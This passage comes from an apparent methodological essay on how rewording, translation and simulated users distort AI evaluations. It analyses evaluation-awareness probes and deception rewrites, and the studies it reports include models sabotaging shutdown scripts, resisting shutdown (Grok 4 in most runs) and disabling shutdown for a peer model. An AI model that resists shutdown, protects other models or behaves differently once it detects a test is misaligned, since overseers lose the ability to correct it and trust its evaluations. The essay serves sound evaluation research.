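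The classifier is a linear probe, a term from interpretability research that has nothing to do with probes in the sense of test questions. A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, took activations from Llama 3.3 70B in testing and deployment contexts, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction v that separates the two groups. To score a new prompt x with T tokens, the classifier computes

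s(x) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ(x) · v,

where hₜ(x) is the activation for token t. In the version that Xiong and colleagues used, a higher score means closer to real use, and the dividing line is 0.103. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the classifier ranks them correctly about 82% of the time on the dataset its makers used to select it.

Deception fell in all six target models after rewriting, though for the smallest, GPT-OSS 20B, the change was well within what chance could produce. The table gives the number of answers under each label before and after rewriting.

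| Target model | Deceptive | Honest | Refusal | Awareness elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 350 → 204 | 21 → 83 | 0 → 83 | 1.294 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 205 → 97 | 24 → 141 | 142 → 133 | 1.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336 → 204 | 23 → 72 | 12 → 95 | 1.173 |
| GPT-4.1 | 234 → 147 | 54 → 73 | 82 → 150 | 0.759 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 342 → 258 | 21 → 50 | 7 → 62 | 0.748 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 291 → 281 | 49 → 54 | 31 → 36 | 0.090 |

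On average, the share of deceptive answers fell by 25.49 percentage points, while honest answers rose by 12.63 and refusals by 12.82. The abstract lists Claude as having the largest fall in deception (29.11 points), but the paper's results show larger falls for Llama (39.08) and Gemini (35.58).

Xiong and colleagues summarise each model's change in one number, which they call awareness elasticity:

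AE = (Σ Tᵢⱼwᵢⱼ / Σ Tᵢⱼ) × (1 / 0.3).

Here Tᵢⱼ is the number of items whose label changed from i to j, and wᵢⱼ is a weight for how desirable the change is. A change from deceptive to honest or to refusal has a weight of 1, and a change from either of those to deceptive has a weight of −1. A change from refusal to honest has a weight of 0.5, and the reverse has a weight of −0.5. The 0.3 is the relative rise in the average classifier score, from 0.056 to 0.073. If 100 of 371 answers changed from deceptive to honest and nothing else changed, the elasticity would be (100/371)/0.3, or about 0.9.

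The 0.3 is the same for every model, so it does not affect their ranking. The weights cause a more serious problem because they let changes in opposite directions cancel, as happens with benchmark scores. A model that moved 100 answers from deceptive to honest and another 100 from honest to deceptive would have an elasticity of zero. A model that lied more when it took a prompt for real use would get a negative value, even though it would be very sensitive to the difference between tests and real use. Elasticity measures net improvement after rewriting, and it measures evaluation awareness only if the rewriting changed nothing except how much the prompt resembled a test.

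### What the rewrites ask for

The paper's main example casts doubt on that condition. In it, an employee wants to harm a co-worker, Emily, and win a promotion they are both competing for.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the employee? | The model, playing a part | The user |
| Who puts the question? | A fictional colleague | The user |
| What should the model supply? | The employee's reply | Advice on what to say |
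| What does the employee want? | To spread false rumours | To "subtly reinforce negative perceptions" of Emily's work |

The rewrite keeps the topic and the people, but the model now advises someone who wants to mislead a colleague instead of playing a liar. In the original, a deceptive answer is a line of dialogue that follows the instruction to play the character. A model that drafts the same line in response to the rewrite is, as far as it can tell, helping a user harm a real person. A developer might reasonably want a model to go along with the first request and decline the second. The rewrite also omits the claim that the rumours are false, so it changes the content as well as the request.

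Rewording another item changed the judge's label for Claude's answer from deceptive to honest. In the original, the model must play an employee who has missed a deadline and might make excuses, and the manager asks why the deadline was missed. Claude blamed technical problems with software integration. In the rewrite, the user has missed the deadline and asks what to tell the manager. Claude advised the user to be honest and suggested how to take responsibility. Claude may be no more truthful in the rewrite, where it gave sensible advice, than in the original, where it played the role it was given.

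The labels become harder to apply after the change. The reference answers are things the character might say, but the rewritten prompt calls for advice. The judge's instructions also count an answer as a refusal if it discusses honesty instead of attempting a reply, so Claude's advice about the missed deadline could have been labelled a refusal. Two people checked a sample of 500 labels and agreed very closely with the judge (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). This supports the labelling of individual answers, but it doesn't establish that "honest" refers to the same behaviour before and after rewriting.

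The change of speaker comes from the rewriting instructions, which tell Claude 3.5 Sonnet to end with a question from the narrator and offer "what should I say when ...?" as a pattern. All three rewrites that the paper prints in full turn a role-play into a request for advice. The instructions also require the rewriter to preserve facts, constraints and intent, which is hard to do while changing the speaker and the request. Choosing the highest-scoring of seven rewrites could move the meaning further from the original, since the classifier gives higher scores to text that looks less like a test, regardless of what it means.

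A change of request would also explain why the target models became less deceptive when the prompts looked more like real use. Researchers usually worry that models behave better when they recognise a test, and Xiong and colleagues themselves call benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds". The result is therefore puzzling if the rewrites changed only realism, but unsurprising if the original prompts told the models to act as liars and the rewritten prompts asked them for advice.

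The classifier scores give only limited support to the realism explanation. Rewriting raised the share of prompts above the dividing line of 0.103 from 14.8% to 26.4% (about 98 of 371), so the classifier still placed nearly three quarters on the test side. Llama gave at least 145 fewer deceptive answers after rewriting. Even if all 98 prompts above the line contributed to that fall, at least 47 of the changed answers must have come from prompts still below it. Xiong and colleagues could fairly reply that realism is a matter of degree and that crossing the line need not have any special effect.

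As a control, they also perturbed sentences at random. Only 15.1% of the resulting prompts passed the dividing line, almost the same share as for the originals. But they report only classifier scores for this control, not the target models' answers. The control therefore shows that targeted rewriting raises the score more than random changes do, but not that realism caused the fall in deception. Showing that would require testing how the models behave when a rewrite changes the speaker and the request but still looks like a test.

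It is also unclear what a higher score means. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained similar classifiers on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, then had a model rewrite the user messages in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. The classifier labelled 94.5% of these as evaluations, but almost none when the rewrites made the messages more formal without changing their structure. Adding training examples that separated format from context reduced the 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova tested only Llama 3.1 8B and used a different training method from Nguyen and colleagues, so the result may not apply to their classifier. But Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that prompts their classifier labelled as tests tended to have more structure, and Xiong and colleagues based their rewriting instructions on that finding. Removing labels and lists could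 have raised the scores without making the situations more believable.

The classifier in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) was trained on 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style and length, and differ only in wording that indicates a test or real use. Rewriting a prompt may do little to conceal a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), rewriting the system prompt reduced the ability to tell tests from real use by at most 0.102 in any of the 35 open models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

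Xiong and colleagues have answers to some of these objections. They had a model write notes on what each rewrite changed, and they manually audited all 371 rewrites for agreement with the original intent. If "intent" means what the character in the story is trying to achieve, the audit may well be right, because the employee in the example still wants to harm Emily and the athlete in another still wants to conceal doping. But they don't describe criteria that would have caught a change in who speaks or in what the model has to produce, and the examples they printed passed the audit.

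They also found that prompts with larger gains in classifier score more often moved from deceptive to honest or refusal. This fits their explanation that realism caused the change, but it also fits the change of request if the rewrites that changed the request most also gained most. The Emily rewrite raised the score by 0.088 and the doping rewrite by 0.078, against an average of 0.017. They acknowledge that Llama's elasticity may be artificially high because the classifier uses Llama's own activations. That doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini changed nearly as much, which either realism or the change of request could account for.

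The experiment shows that rewording can greatly change how often models produce deceptive text, but how much of the change reflects evaluation awareness is still unknown. A better comparison would keep the model in the employee's role and vary only the formatting and tone.

### Clarified instructions for shutdown

In the Emily example, the rewording obscured what the test was about. An evaluator can also change a request by making it clearer, as happened in a dispute over whether AI models resist being shut down.

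Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment that the company's interpretability team ran to find out why. The model had to keep calling a command for new tasks until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. On the third call, it learned that the next call would shut it down, so allowing the shutdown meant failing the task.

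The team counted a model as compliant only if it called the command again at once. It tested four versions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each:

| Instructions | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning and an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep calling the command | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

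Gemini's 7% counts only the runs in which it made the call immediately. Attempts to submit answers early, save results or read the shutdown script counted as non-compliance, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with each of the two clarified versions. When the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time.

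The team concluded from Gemini's written reasoning that the model was trying to finish the task, not to survive. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these runs, its reasoning also included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. An instruction is a poor test of a model's willingness to obey orders if it is unclear whether the instruction is an order or part of a puzzle.

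BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a small replication from a one-week project in December 2025. With Palisade's wording, o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, it did so in none of 100 runs. That is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the result confirms that the rewording has a large effect but not that it eliminates the behaviour.

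Whether DeepMind's clarification repaired the test depends on what the test was meant to measure, and the two changes it made have to be judged separately. The instruction to keep calling the command fixed a measurement error. Some runs had counted as non-compliant because Gemini stopped issuing commands as a way of accepting the shutdown. Gemini was already trying to do what the evaluators wanted, and the new wording let it do so in a way they would recognise.

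Telling the model that shutdown takes precedence has a different effect, because it settles the conflict between finishing the task and allowing the shutdown. If the evaluation is meant to measure obedience to a clear shutdown order, this is also a repair, since it rules out a reading the evaluator never intended. But if it is meant to measure how a model sets priorities when its instructions conflict, the evaluator has now made the choice that the model was supposed to make. The new version instead tests whether the model follows an explicit ranking. Both tests are useful, but a perfect score on one is weak evidence of how the model would do on the other.

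An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by writing down the ideal response to the original probe and the reason for it, then checking whether the clarification includes either. If it does, the probe becomes a test of following instructions. The model still has to work out the response if the clarification only removes misunderstandings about the situation.

Self-preservation is harder to fit into this scheme. The original version can't measure it well, because a model may avoid shutdown just to finish its maths. The clarified version rules out that explanation, so resistance there would have been stronger evidence of self-preservation, particularly after the threat to wipe the model. But compliance shows only that an explicit order outweighed any wish to continue. DeepMind's team accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation could remain, and argues that this environment is too sensitive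 to wording to detect one. The test with the shutdown after the task shows that the models don't resist every shutdown, but it is similarly limited because it removes the conflict between finishing the task and allowing shutdown that produced the resistance.

Ambiguity also cannot explain all the resistance equally well. BlueDot's replication already told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". That is fairly clear about which instruction comes first, yet o4-mini still sometimes bypassed the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews results from a later Palisade study of 13 models. Without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. Including such an instruction in the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when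 the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction was worded to take priority over "literally any other instruction".

For o3 and GPT-5, these figures could be explained by unclear priorities. For Grok 4, they look more like poor compliance with an instruction that most readers would understand. Thorstad regards the DeepMind result as a reason for caution about claims that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. But DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, so the 100% compliance it found doesn't settle the hardest case. DeepMind also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in its environment than its own prompts did, so two sets of instructions that both seem to put shutdown first can produce different results.

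DeepMind's team saw the original behaviour as a sign of accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intends. The unclear wording is somewhat useful for testing that risk, because people who deploy agents will also write instructions that conflict in ways they didn't foresee. Removing the ambiguity makes the test better at detecting deliberate resistance but worse at detecting these accidents.

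Evaluators can also create a conflict by stressing the importance of a goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which scheming or sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress a goal. The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. If so, removing it makes the test more representative of business use, even though it changes what the test asks for. But emphasis on goals doesn't explain every such result. A researcher at Berkeley told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis, yet in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model it had worked well with.

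### Paraphrased opinion questions

A relay can also change a request without trying to change the speaker, add realism or resolve a conflict. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, had GPT-4o mini write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. Five models answered with "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For the most consistent models, an average of about 90% of the answers to each question matched the most common one.

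That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answers yes would reach 100%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B to 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 and Llama agreed with each other 92.9% of the time. This would make sense if both gave one answer to most questions, but Alhetelah and Ahmad don't report how often each answer occurred.

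One of the researchers checked the paraphrases and corrected about 7% of them, but the example in the paper still includes questions to which a careful person could give different answers. The original question is whether higher education should cost students nothing. One paraphrase is whether governments should eliminate university tuition fees, and another is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Students who pay no tuition fees still have to pay rent, and someone may think free university is fair but a poor use of public money. A model that answers yes to the fairness question and no to the tuition question may therefore have a consistent opinion. The same problem affects political questionnaires, where small differences in what a statement commits someone to can decide whether it makes sense for them to agree.

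## Translation and chains of restatement

Evaluators can read a paraphrase of their own question, but few can read every translation of it. Someone who writes a test in English and has it translated into Bengali, Thai and Swahili often sees only the scores. A low score in one language may mean the model is weak or the translation is bad, and the evaluator needs help to find out which.

### Errors in fluent translations

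Mistranslated small words cause many of the errors in arithmetic questions. Peter and colleagues, who found the German question that had lost its "not", also found one that changed the price of an orange from "5 less" than a watermelon to "5 times less". In the English version of another question, every second glass costs 60% of the usual $5. The German version discounts every glass after the first, so four glasses cost $14 instead of $16. Professional translators wrote these sentences in fluent German, so a reader who hadn't seen the English would not notice the errors.

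Mistranslated idioms tend to be easier to notice than changes in politeness, since a literal translation of "raining cats and dogs" makes no sense in most languages. English has one word for "you", but a translator working into German, French or Spanish has to choose between a familiar and a formal one, which adds information about the speakers' relationship that the English left out. This won't affect the answer to an arithmetic question, but it could matter in a test of whether a model defers to the person it is talking to.

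Translation can also cause problems in the answer options of multiple-choice tests. If a language has no short equivalent for a technical term, the translator may have to explain it, which can make the correct option longer than the others or reveal its meaning. The ParaEval experiments showed that rewording the options within one language can change which one a model picks, so evaluators need to check translated options as carefully as the questions.

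### What the errors cost

*PISA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, gives an error rate for machine translation. Its questions come from PISA, the OECD's international school assessment. GPT-4 translated them, and native speakers checked a random 50 in each of five languages. They found no errors in 88% of the French items, 86% of the German and Chinese, 82% of the Italian and 76% of the Spanish. Most of the mistakes were minor.

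*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) fits a logistic regression that predicts whether a model answers a translated question correctly, controlling for the model's English results and for faults in the English source. A translation error was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, or 6 to 11 points among questions solvable in English.

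If 12 to 24% of a test's questions contained such an error, and each error lowered accuracy on that question by 6 to 8 points, accuracy on the whole test would fall by only one or two points. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different benchmarks. Some translations lower scores far more. The same paper cites earlier work on a Spanish version of MMLU, where mistranslations lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 6 to 13%.

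An average also hides questions that translation has made impossible to answer correctly. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), which classifies models' reasoning failures, describes a machine-translated problem whose reference answer nobody could reach from the Chinese text alone. A Chinese reviewer marked the model's answer wrong but noted that the model had solved the problem it was given. Defective items directly caused the study's only two scores of 0.0%, for Bengali and Chinese in one round of the test. The other three serious defects were in languages with middling scores, so an evaluator who investigated only suspiciously low scores would have missed them. An automatic comparison of the numbers in the original and the translation caught only some of the defects.

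Mistranslation and faulty scoring can together produce a large gap in scores between languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% on the original English version of MGSM and 80.0% on the French. Peter and colleagues changed the program that reads the answers so that it accepted French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand. This raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score rose to 99.6%, so the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions out of 250. Gemma 3 27B improved even more in Bengali, from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because the old program could not read Bengali numerals.

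However, their method of correction favours small gaps. They looked for bad translations among the questions that most of the strong models failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these again, and retested the models on the new versions. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or, where they judged the English ambiguous, reworded the original. They would have done the same with a sound translation that models found hard in French. Still, the errors they print are real, and some gaps remain on the corrected test, where GPT-OSS 20B scores 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. For the strongest models, the original gaps came mostly from flaws in the test, but some weaker models do seem to be worse in some languages.

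### Language or wording?

Opinion questions have no answer key, so evaluators can't detect a bad translation by looking for wrong answers. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements, in its official English, Spanish and French versions. They sent each statement in its own request, four times, and the model replied with a number from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Eighteen statements count towards an economic score, where lower is more left-wing, and 43 count towards a social score, where lower is more libertarian.

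For each model, the shift between a language l and English is

Δ = (1/c) Σ_q (w̄_q,l − w̄_q,English),

where w̄ is the average number of points that the model's answers to statement q contribute to the score, and c is 8 for the economic score and 19.5 for the social one. GPT-3.5's economic score moved from −5.65 in English to −3.53 in Spanish and −0.87 in French. Changing from English to either language also reversed the order of four or five of the ten possible pairs of models on each axis, although some of those pairs were nearly tied.

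The official versions might differ slightly in meaning, so the researchers made two more sets. For the first, they used the translation program DeepL to translate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French. For the second, they used DeepL to translate each official version into German and back, which produced paraphrases in all three languages. The table shows the difference between the Spanish and English economic scores.

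| Model | Official versions | DeepL Spanish, original English | Both paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

A new Spanish translation worded 55 of the 62 statements differently but left the overall pattern much the same. Paraphrasing the statements in both languages changed the pattern. GPT-3.5 no longer looked more right-wing in Spanish, and three models that had shown almost no difference between the official versions now looked more left-wing in Spanish.

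The English questionnaire probably explains much of this. It is the same in the first two columns and different in the third, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that the paraphrased English moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. In the table, the difference between Spanish and English fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points for four models. Most of the new gap could therefore have opened because the English scores moved right while the Spanish ones stayed roughly where they were. Rewording within English mattered at least as much as changing to Spanish, since the average difference between official Spanish and official English, ignoring direction, was 0.8 points.

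Some differences between languages remain after rewording. GPT-3.5 scored 4.2 points more authoritarian in French than in English with the official versions, 3.5 points more with DeepL's French and 3.8 points more with the paraphrases.

The answers to individual statements look steadier than the scores. Across all five models, the correlation between the answers to the original and paraphrased statements was 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. For individual models, it ranged from 0.79 (GPT-3.5 in French) to 0.97 (GPT-5.2 in Spanish). But if rewording made a model agree more with every statement by the same small amount, the correlation would be perfect and the political score could still change. The correlation also covers all 62 statements, while only 18 affect the economic score.

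The researchers don't claim to have isolated the effect of language or of wording. They collected the answers to each version in separate sessions, and translating a statement through German may change its meaning as well as its wording. They audited the official Spanish translation for changes in meaning and flagged ten items. Leaving these out did not reverse any of the Spanish–English shifts they considered robust. They also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues, which found very few significant differences among five Western European languages using a different set of political statements. An evaluator who finds that a model's political answers differ between two languages also needs to know how much they differ between two wordings in the same language.

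### Back-translation

Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a round trip through German to produce new wordings. Evaluators more often use a round trip to check a translation that they cannot read:

1. A translator puts the original question into the target language.
2. A second translator, who has not seen the original, puts the result back into the original language.
3. The evaluator compares the returned text with the original.
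4. If they differ, someone who reads both languages finds out which translator caused the difference and corrects the outward version if necessary.

Translating the text back would have caught the discount on every glass after the first, because a competent second translator would have returned "each additional glass". This check works less well when the second translator recognises a mistake and repairs it. Suppose the first translator renders "raining cats and dogs" word for word. A second translator who knows English will guess where the odd phrase came from and restore the idiom. The returned text then matches the original, even though the target model receives a sentence about falling animals.

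Two translators can also make matching mistakes. If both wrongly associate a foreign word with "nephew", the first may translate "nephew" as that word and the second may translate it back as "nephew". This is more likely when the same model translates in both directions.

If 15 of 100 translated questions are faulty and the second translator unknowingly repairs five of them, the comparison flags only the other ten. The evaluator corrects those and accepts the remaining 90, five of which are still wrong. The second translator can also garble a good translation and raise a false alarm, but this only wastes some of the evaluator's time. Differences that English doesn't express are lost in the translation back into English, so the comparison can't show whether the first translator chose the formal or the familiar "you".

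Large cross-national surveys often rely on a team instead. In the European Social Survey, two translators each translate the questionnaire in parallel and then go through both versions with a reviewer. Someone with final responsibility settles the remaining disagreements, and the team tests the questionnaire on respondents. Everyone who judges the translation can read it, so no one has to infer its quality from an English copy. If one translator had written "every second glass" and the other "each additional glass", the review would have exposed the problem.

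A team costs more, and its members can still share a misreading. Software can supply the parallel versions cheaply, but a reader still has to compare them. The official and DeepL Spanish translations of the Political Compass differ in 55 of 62 statements, and only someone who knows Spanish can tell which differences affect the meaning.

### Scoring the meaning that survives

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses round-trip translation to rate models as translators. Each model translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then, in separate requests, translates its own versions back. Three judge models compare the returned English with the original and rate it from 1 to 5. Their average ratings correlated fairly well (0.78) with those of three professional linguists.

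| Score | Meaning retained |
|---|---|
| 5 | All of it, though the wording may differ |
| 4 | Most of it, with a small loss of detail or nuance |
| 3 | The core, but an important part is gone or altered, such as a quantity or an implication |
| 2 | Some, but a large part is missing or wrong |
| 1 | Little or none |

For most sentences, the judges also receive a note on what the returned version must preserve. In one example, a speaker says "I'm not saying he lied" and adds that his figures don't quite match the source documents. The speaker is hinting at dishonesty but could deny doing so. A returned version in which the speaker is "not formally accusing him of lying" keeps the hint and gets a 5. A version that says only that the figures "just don't match" gets a 3 because it loses the hint, even though it keeps every stated fact.

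A graded scale gives an evaluator more information than a verdict of same or different, but very different patterns of loss can produce the same average. Four strong recent models averaged between 4.3 and 4.5 over the full set of sentences. An average of 4.4 could mean that 60% of the sentences lost a little nuance and the rest lost nothing, or that 15% lost their meaning completely and the rest came back intact. The first case would hardly affect an arithmetic test, but the second would ruin about one question in seven.

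Results vary widely by language. On the harder half of the sentences, the average rating across all models was about 4.5 for German and 2.2 for Fijian, so machine translation is least reliable in languages for which an evaluator will probably struggle to find a reviewer. Burkert and colleagues also tested 133 candidate sentences to see what still causes errors. Frontier models mostly preserved numbers, dates and idioms, but were worse at preserving who did what. "She dismissed his concerns" could come back as "the concerns were dismissed", which would spoil a question about who was responsible.

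The scale has the weaknesses of back-translation. A literal translation of "cats and dogs" would earn a 5 if the model restored the idiom when translating back, and Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel out. They cite earlier research in which round-trip quality correlated with the quality of the outward translation, which supports using the scale to rank translators but not relying on the score for any particular sentence. They also instruct the judges to ignore differences in register. That is appropriate for measuring meaning, but it makes the score unsuitable for checking a test in which tone or politeness matters.

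### Several relays in a row

The paraphrased Spanish statements in the political study had been translated three times, from English to Spanish, then to German, then back to Spanish. Other evaluators might translate a test, have a program paraphrase it and give the result to a simulated user to convey. A small error rate at each step can add up to a large one.

Suppose each relay keeps an item intact 97% of the time, independently of the other relays. The share of items still intact after n relays is then 0.97ⁿ, which is 94% after two relays and 86% after five. In a test of 250 questions, about 35 would be damaged after five relays, before reaching the target model.

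The errors are unlikely to be independent, because some questions are harder to restate than others. If every relay damaged the same 3% of questions, 97% would survive all five steps. If each damaged a different 3%, 85% would survive. So 86% is close to the worst case, provided that relays damage reworded text no more often than the original. Experiments with long chains suggest that this assumption may not hold.

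Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times in a row. One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two round trips through Thai, the story was still nearly right. In the version after ten, a bus was fined $50,000, so the car's value had become the penalty. In the version after 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation.

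The researchers had a judge model split each returned text into separate claims and check them against the original. Accuracy is the share of those claims that are true to the original, so it doesn't count omissions. Accuracy fell most slowly with French, German and Dutch, and fastest with Thai. With Llama 3.1 8B and news stories, the average decline was more than four times as steep for Thai as for French.

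In the most complicated chain, each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order before returning to English. Only 5.4% of the claims matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% did after 100. Most of the loss came early. A constant rate of loss that left 5.4% after ten rounds would have left practically nothing after 100, so a single rate per step describes this chain badly. The researchers see the steep decline as a sign that adding languages increases distortion, but each of these rounds contained five translations, compared with three in the simpler chains. Some of the extra loss per round may have come from translating more often.

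The changes also tend to go in a consistent direction. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps in which models rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it. They measured four properties (toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length) and fitted a line to each:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads towards a fixed value, I/(1 − s), called an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. If the strength is 0.8, for example, a text would end the chain at a fifth of its original distance from the attractor.

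Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. A test of how a model responds to an abusive user could therefore become milder at each step, even if the relays kept the user's request. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Such changes accumulate, so the last version may be far from the first even if each relay's edit seems harmless compared with the version it received. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss this, so the final text needs to be compared with the original.

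Perez and colleagues found weaker attractors when models had to rephrase a text than when they could continue it freely, and rephrasing largely preserved how positive the texts were. In the translation experiments, stricter instructions not to add, omit or change details preserved more of the facts, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. With French and a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. Once a relay has put a text into its usual wording, it may keep reproducing that wording, which is another reason the loss at one step is a poor guide to the loss at the next.

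Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the models in the attractor experiments are now old. Current models probably lose less at each step, though the M-GATE ratings suggest they still lose something in a single round trip. Evaluators can also keep their chains short. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used DeepL to translate the English directly into both Spanish and French, so a mistake in the Spanish could not pass into the French.

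## Simulated and human users who pass on a task in conversation

A simulated or human user who passes on a task in conversation spreads it over several messages, whereas a translator gives the target model the whole question at once. Each message depends partly on what the target model has just written. The user therefore affects when the model receives information as well as how it is worded, and two models tested on the same task may receive quite different texts.

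### From a written brief to a conversation

Tau-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, gives its user simulator a written brief. In one example, which appears in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The target model never receives this brief. It has the shop's policies and tools for looking up and changing orders, and has to find out from the conversation what the customer wants.

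The simulator writes each message from the brief and the conversation so far. It might mention both exchanges at the start or deal with the keyboard first. The alternative plan matters only if the right keyboard is out of stock. As in *EVA-Bench*, the agent passes only if the final database matches the one correct state, so it fails if the simulator forgets the alternative plan and accepts a silent keyboard. The agent's messages must also contain any information the brief asks for.

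Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, control the simulator more tightly. They split each task in advance into pieces that each contain one item of information. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others say that he is fighting his sister, how fast he works, how many he wants and how fast they melt. The conversation then runs as follows:

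1. The simulator, GPT-4o mini, sends the first piece, which always gives the general aim.
2. The target model replies. If a classifier finds an attempted answer in the reply, a program extracts and scores it.
3. The simulator reads the conversation, picks the remaining piece that fits best and rewords it to suit the exchange. If the target model has asked how many snowballs Jay needs, for example, the natural choice is the piece with the 60.
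4. The conversation continues with at most one new piece per turn, until the target model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out.

Nobody tells the target model that more information is coming. If it answers before it receives the detail about melting, it will probably say three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting.

### Tasks delivered in pieces

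Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions from six kinds of task in this way and tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each condition. In one condition, a control, the model received the original instruction verbatim. Scores in conversation were on average 39% lower than with the original instructions, in relative terms, so a model that scored 90 on the originals would score about 55 in conversation.

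The splitting could have caused this by itself. The pieces are short and informal, and some detail may have gone missing when a model wrote them. To check, the researchers added a condition called CONCAT, in which the target model receives all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Scores in this condition averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, show the pattern:

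| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

If splitting the question had dropped the detail about the melting snowballs, the model would have failed with the list too. The CONCAT results therefore rule out lost information and awkward wording in the prepared pieces as the main cause of the drop in scores. Weaker models lost more in this condition, with Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku both at 91.6% of their original scores, so rewording may explain slightly more of their loss.

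The 95.1% is partly a result of selection, however. Before the main experiment, the researchers discarded any instruction for which the list scored less than 80% of the original, whether in the normal order or shuffled. This was a sensible way to remove bad splits, and it doesn't weaken the comparison between the list and the conversation, because both use the same remaining instructions. But the 95.1% doesn't show how well a model splits tasks without such a filter.

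CONCAT also doesn't test what the simulator does afterwards. The list contains the pieces as prepared, but in the conversation GPT-4o mini rewords each one again and could leave something out. To check for this, the researchers rely on reading a sample of the conversations. They report errors by the simulator or the scoring programs in fewer than 5% of conversations, and errors that put the target model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%.

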